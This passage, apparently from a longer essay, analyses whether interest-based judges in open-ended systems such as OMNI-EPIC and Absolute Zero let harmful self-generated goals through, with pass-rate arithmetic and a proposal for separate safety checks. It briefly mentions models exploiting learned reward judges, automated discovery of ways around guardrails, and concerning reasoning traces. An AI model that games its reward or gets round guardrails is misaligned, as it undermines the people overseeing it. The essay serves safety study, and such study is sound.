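A clever prank is harder to classify. Suppose the robot hides forty rubber ducks in the study just before its owner starts work. This is surprising, novel and fun to watch, so it meets three of the five criteria in the prompt for OMNI-EPIC's second judge, which requires only one. The prank hurts nobody, but some people would endorse it and others wouldn't, and the owner's opinion matters far more here than the average. A model can estimate how most people feel about pranks, but it can't learn from general human text whether this owner has a deadline.

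Whether even a simple task is acceptable can depend on its setting. In one training task that Faldor et al. print, the robot has to destroy a tower of ten blocks. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a playroom a child may have built the tower. OMNI-EPIC's judge receives no description of where the skill might later be used.

### Would a safety-trained judge object without being asked?

The best defence of relying on an interest filter is that developers train current chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Such a model might reject the pathogen even if the prompt mentioned only interest. That would be a benefit even if interest and worth were unrelated. But this is a different argument from the original one, because the protection would come from safety training, which makes the model's answers differ from a pure judgment of human interest. A designer who switched to a model without that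 training could lose the protection without noticing, because the filter might still remove dull tasks just as well.

There are also reasons to doubt that the training would carry over. Refusal training mostly concerns requests for help, and a judge that calls a pathogen project interesting isn't helping anyone make the pathogen. It may be answering honestly. The harm can also be hard to see. OMNI-EPIC's judge receives a long program full of sizes and coordinates, and a prompt that describes the judge as an expert in reinforcement learning.

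The surrounding software can cancel an objection as well. In OMNI's Crafter experiments, GPT-3 had to mark each task "True" or "False". Zhang and colleagues regenerated any response that broke this format, and when GPT-3 left a task unanswered, they put the question to it again. This is a sensible way to handle formatting errors. But if a safety-trained model replied "I can't help with that", the same software would treat the refusal as a missing answer and repeat the question. Suppose the model refuses 80% of the time, independently on each try. The chance that it gives at least one usable answer in ten tries is

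1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

The answer could still be "False", but the system would have thrown away the clearest warning it received.

AutoRT is the closest experimental evidence, although its filter judged whether a robot could do a task, not whether the task was interesting. Without written rules, the filter hardly distinguished acceptable proposals from unacceptable ones. A newer model might do much better.

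The experiments on OMNI and OMNI-EPIC don't measure how often their judges pass harmful goals. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write 100 pairs of tasks that need the same skill, such as opening a jammed lock for its owner and opening it for a burglar, then give each task to the judge separately, mixed with ordinary proposals. If the judge passed 30% of the harmless versions and 60% of the harmful ones, 100 pairs would be more than enough to show the difference. Repeating the test with one added sentence about harm would show how much that sentence changes the pass rate for harmful tasks.

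### What happens to rare harmful goals

Suppose a proposer suggests 1,000 goals, of which 10 are harmful, and the judge considers only interest. Let h be the harmful share of the proposals, a the rate at which harmful goals pass and b the rate at which harmless ones pass. The harmful share of the accepted goals is

ha / (ha + (1 − h)b).

If a and b are equal, they cancel and the share stays at h, however strict the judge is. The table shows this case and two others. Its last column assumes the system generates proposals until it has accepted 1,000.

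| Pass rates | Harmful goals accepted | Harmless goals accepted | Harmful share | Harmful goals per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 990 | 1% | 10 |
| 30% for all goals | 3 | 297 | 1% | 10 |
| 60% for harmful goals, 30% for others | 6 | 297 | 2% | 20 |
| 3% for harmful goals, 30% for others | 0.3 | 297 | 0.1% | 1 |

A judge that passes 30% of harmful and harmless goals alike doesn't change the share of goals that are harmful. If 10 of 1,000 proposed goals are harmful, only about 3 of them pass, but the agent also has fewer goals of every other kind. OMNI-EPIC replaces each rejected task with a new one. To fill 1,000 places at a pass rate of 30%, the proposer has to suggest about 3,300 goals. About 33 of those will be harmful, and about 10 of the harmful ones will pass, which is as many as the agent would train on without a filter.

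We don't know which row is closest to the truth. Harmful goals might pass more often because they are rare in the archive and therefore look novel. They might pass less often because of the judge's safety training, or because many of them are dull, like breaking one plate after another. A single pass rate for all goals is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether harmful goals pass more or less often than others. In the OMNI-EPIC run where the judge rejected one task out of 23, that task could have been the only harmful one, or the rejection could have had nothing to do with harm.

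OMNI handles rejected tasks differently, by multiplying their weight by 0.001. This works well for boring tasks, but a safety filter has to set the weight of harmful tasks to exactly zero. Suppose a judge recognises all 10 harmful tasks in a list of 1,000, and the system gives them and 690 boring tasks the reduced weight. If learning progress is the same for every task, about one attempt in 30,000 will be at a harmful task. AutoRT's robots made about 77,000 attempts, so a project of that size could expect two or three attempts at harmful tasks. Once the agent stopped improving at the accepted tasks, their weights would fall towards zero, and harmful tasks could rise to 1.4% of attempts (10/700).

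These calculations also treat every harmful goal as equally bad. Creating one pathogen is worse than breaking many plates, so even 0.1% might be far too high for a system that can use a laboratory.

### Absolute Zero: learnable tasks with no judge of interest

Some systems don't use a judge of interest. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on puzzles that it wrote for itself. In each puzzle, the model has to work out the output of a short Python program for a given input, an input that produces a known output, or a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code shows whether the answer is right, so no language model has to judge success.

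The same model acts as proposer and solver. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt each puzzle several times and calculates its success rate, s. The reward is

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

With eight attempts, for example, two successes would give the proposer a reward of 0.75 and one success would give 0.875. Eight successes or none would give zero. The proposer therefore gains most from puzzles the solver solves only occasionally. Its prompt also contains earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different. So the system encourages learnability and novelty, but doesn't measure whether people would care about the result.

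Zhao and colleagues used this approach to raise the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model already trained to write programs, from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests, without any problems written by people. Useful learning evidently doesn't always need a judge of interest. But programming puzzles may be an unusually favourable case, because almost any puzzle of the right difficulty gives some practice in reasoning. For a household robot, a task of the right difficulty, such as rearranging the silverware, might not teach anything useful.

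The system has a safety check that protects the computer by rejecting programs that use certain Python packages, such as one that can delete files. But a program that recommended discharging the hospital patients with the fewest visitors first would pass as long as it ran properly and gave the same output twice.

Zhao and colleagues also report that a version they trained from Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced "concerning chains of thought." They call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems need safety-aware training. This is weak evidence against rewarding learnability, because the original Llama model might have produced similar text, and disturbing reasoning is not the same as a harmful goal. Still, it reveals a gap in the checks, which cover the program and the answer but not the reasoning behind them. A judge of interest that read only the finished puzzles would also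 have missed the concerning reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues check answers by running code partly because models can learn to exploit a reward that comes from another neural network. The cases of exploited judges and success detectors showed that this risk is real. But a Python interpreter can't detect whether a program's purpose is harmful, so a system that relies on one needs another way to catch harmful tasks.

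### Searching for interesting failures

An interest filter can also help with safety directly, if people use it to look for problems. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks to test another, the "subject". The scientist wrote each task as code, with instructions and a way to score the answer. It adjusted the difficulty based on how well the subject did, and discarded the task unless it was "interestingly new" compared with similar ones in the archive. The method recorded tasks the subject consistently solved as capabilities and tasks it consistently failed as failures.

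With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter, at a cost of about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues but failed at some much simpler tasks. In one, it had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two steps but didn't replace "dog". With the much smaller Llama 3 8B as the subject, the model's reasoning on a riddle looped until it ran out of space.

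People who reviewed a sample of GPT-4o's tasks considered 92.2% of them clear and valid. They also mostly agreed with the automatic scores, although the scoring passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones. In a safety test, passing a wrong answer is the worse error because it hides a failure.

The choice of scientist affected what the search found. As scientist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many of them stranger than GPT-4o's own, such as inventing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. Even then, the search will miss any hazard that none of the scientists' tasks covers.

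A disturbing discovery can be a success for this system. Lu and colleagues give the example of a new way around a model's guardrails, which developers could fix before releasing the model. But they also suggest that models could train on the tasks the system generates. Although a way around the guardrails should be reported to developers and kept out of training data, the judge of interest would give it the same rating for either purpose.

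It is also unclear how well the method finds dangerous abilities. The failures the paper highlights are mistakes in tasks such as arithmetic, ciphers and following instructions. The human reviewers assessed whether each task was clear, how hard it was and whether the answer was right, but not whether the task was harmful. The results show that a search for interesting tasks can find failures that nobody specified in advance. To find dangerous abilities, a developer would probably do better to ask the scientist to look for them directly, under supervision.

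### Control and creativity

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI: Tensions Between Control and Creativity*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that open-ended systems have a safety problem of their own, which is whether people can control their creativity productively and predictably. Clune and Lehman wrote this before they worked on OMNI, which uses language models to judge interest. A system allowed to pursue any goal will produce some bad surprises, but limiting it to goals that somebody has already approved prevents it from surprising anyone.

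*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) argues that open-ended systems are hard to keep aligned, predictable and under control because they keep changing and build on what they have already produced. A designer who approved of the first hundred goals would therefore have limited reason to trust the ten-thousandth. This counts against testing an interest filter only once, even if it does well.

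Hughes and colleagues are more optimistic about what open-endedness can achieve, but they also expect it to become a safety-critical area of research. Under their definition, an open-ended system whose observers are people has to keep producing things that those people can learn from. This helps with safety, since people have a better chance of stopping a system if they can follow what it is doing. But it isn't enough, because a new pathogen would be no less dangerous if biologists could follow every step of its design and found each one novel and learnable.

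All three papers treat safety as a problem that needs its own work, which is hard to reconcile with leaving it to a judge of interest. Control and creativity may also conflict less than they seem to, because they don't have to apply in the same place. A robot could practise knocking down towers, throwing plates and picking locks in a simulator, then have to pass a strict check before using any of these skills in a house.

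This arrangement works when the harm comes from physical action. It doesn't work for the pathogen, because a detailed design is dangerous even if it exists only on a computer. It also doesn't cover a simulator task whose code could damage the computer that runs it. In those cases the check has to come before the system pursues the goal.

### One combined judge or separate checks

A designer could prompt the interest judge to consider harm as well, or use a separate check for harm. Combining the two requires only one query per goal and lets the judge take the purpose of a task into account. For example, lock-picking is a reasonable skill for a locksmith's robot, and a judge that is told what the skill is for may make a better decision than a general rule against picking locks would.

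A combined prompt has to make safety a separate requirement, though. If a designer added "harmless" as a sixth criterion for OMNI-EPIC's second judge, the filter would get weaker, because a task has to meet only one criterion to pass. A harmless but pointless task would pass, and a dangerous one could still pass because it was creative. The prompt has to require that a task meet at least one of the five existing criteria and also be acceptable.

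A single overall score has a similar weakness, because a high score for interest can make up for a low one on safety. Suppose a judge gives each goal up to 10 points for interest, subtracts up to 5 for harm, and accepts any goal with at least 5. The pathogen gets 10 − 5 = 5 and passes. Checking the backups gets 2 − 0 = 2 and fails. If the judge scores interest and harm separately and a goal must pass on both, the pathogen fails on harm whatever its score for interest. Checking the backups would still fail on interest, so the designer would also need a way to give the agent necessary chores without judging whether they are interesting.

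How much a separate safety check helps depends on its error rates. If the interest judge accepts 6 harmful goals and 297 harmless ones, 2% of the accepted goals are harmful. A safety check that caught 90% of the harmful goals and wrongly rejected 10% of the harmless ones would leave 0.6 harmful goals and about 267 harmless ones, reducing the harmful share to 0.2%. AutoRT's filter missed almost half of the unacceptable tasks in ordinary scenes. At its error rates there, about 2.7 harmful goals and 261 harmless ones would remain, and the harmful share would be 1%, the same as before either filter.

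Separate checks can also receive different inputs. The interest judge needs the task archive, while the safety check needs information about who is in the house and what the robot did yesterday.

If the checks are independent, their order doesn't affect which goals get through, but it does affect what the designer learns. A safety check that runs first examines all 1,000 proposals and has a chance to catch all 10 harmful ones. If it runs after the interest judge, it examines only 303 goals, but the judge has already rejected 4 of the harmful ones as boring, so the designer may never learn that the proposer generates them. With a new proposer, the extra safety checks are probably worthwhile.

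A separate check can also refer difficult cases to a person. The rubber ducks are a natural case to refer, since only the owner knows whether they would be welcome. This needn't take much time. OMNI-EPIC trains its robot for about an hour on each task, so if the check referred one task in fifty, someone would have to answer about one question every two days.
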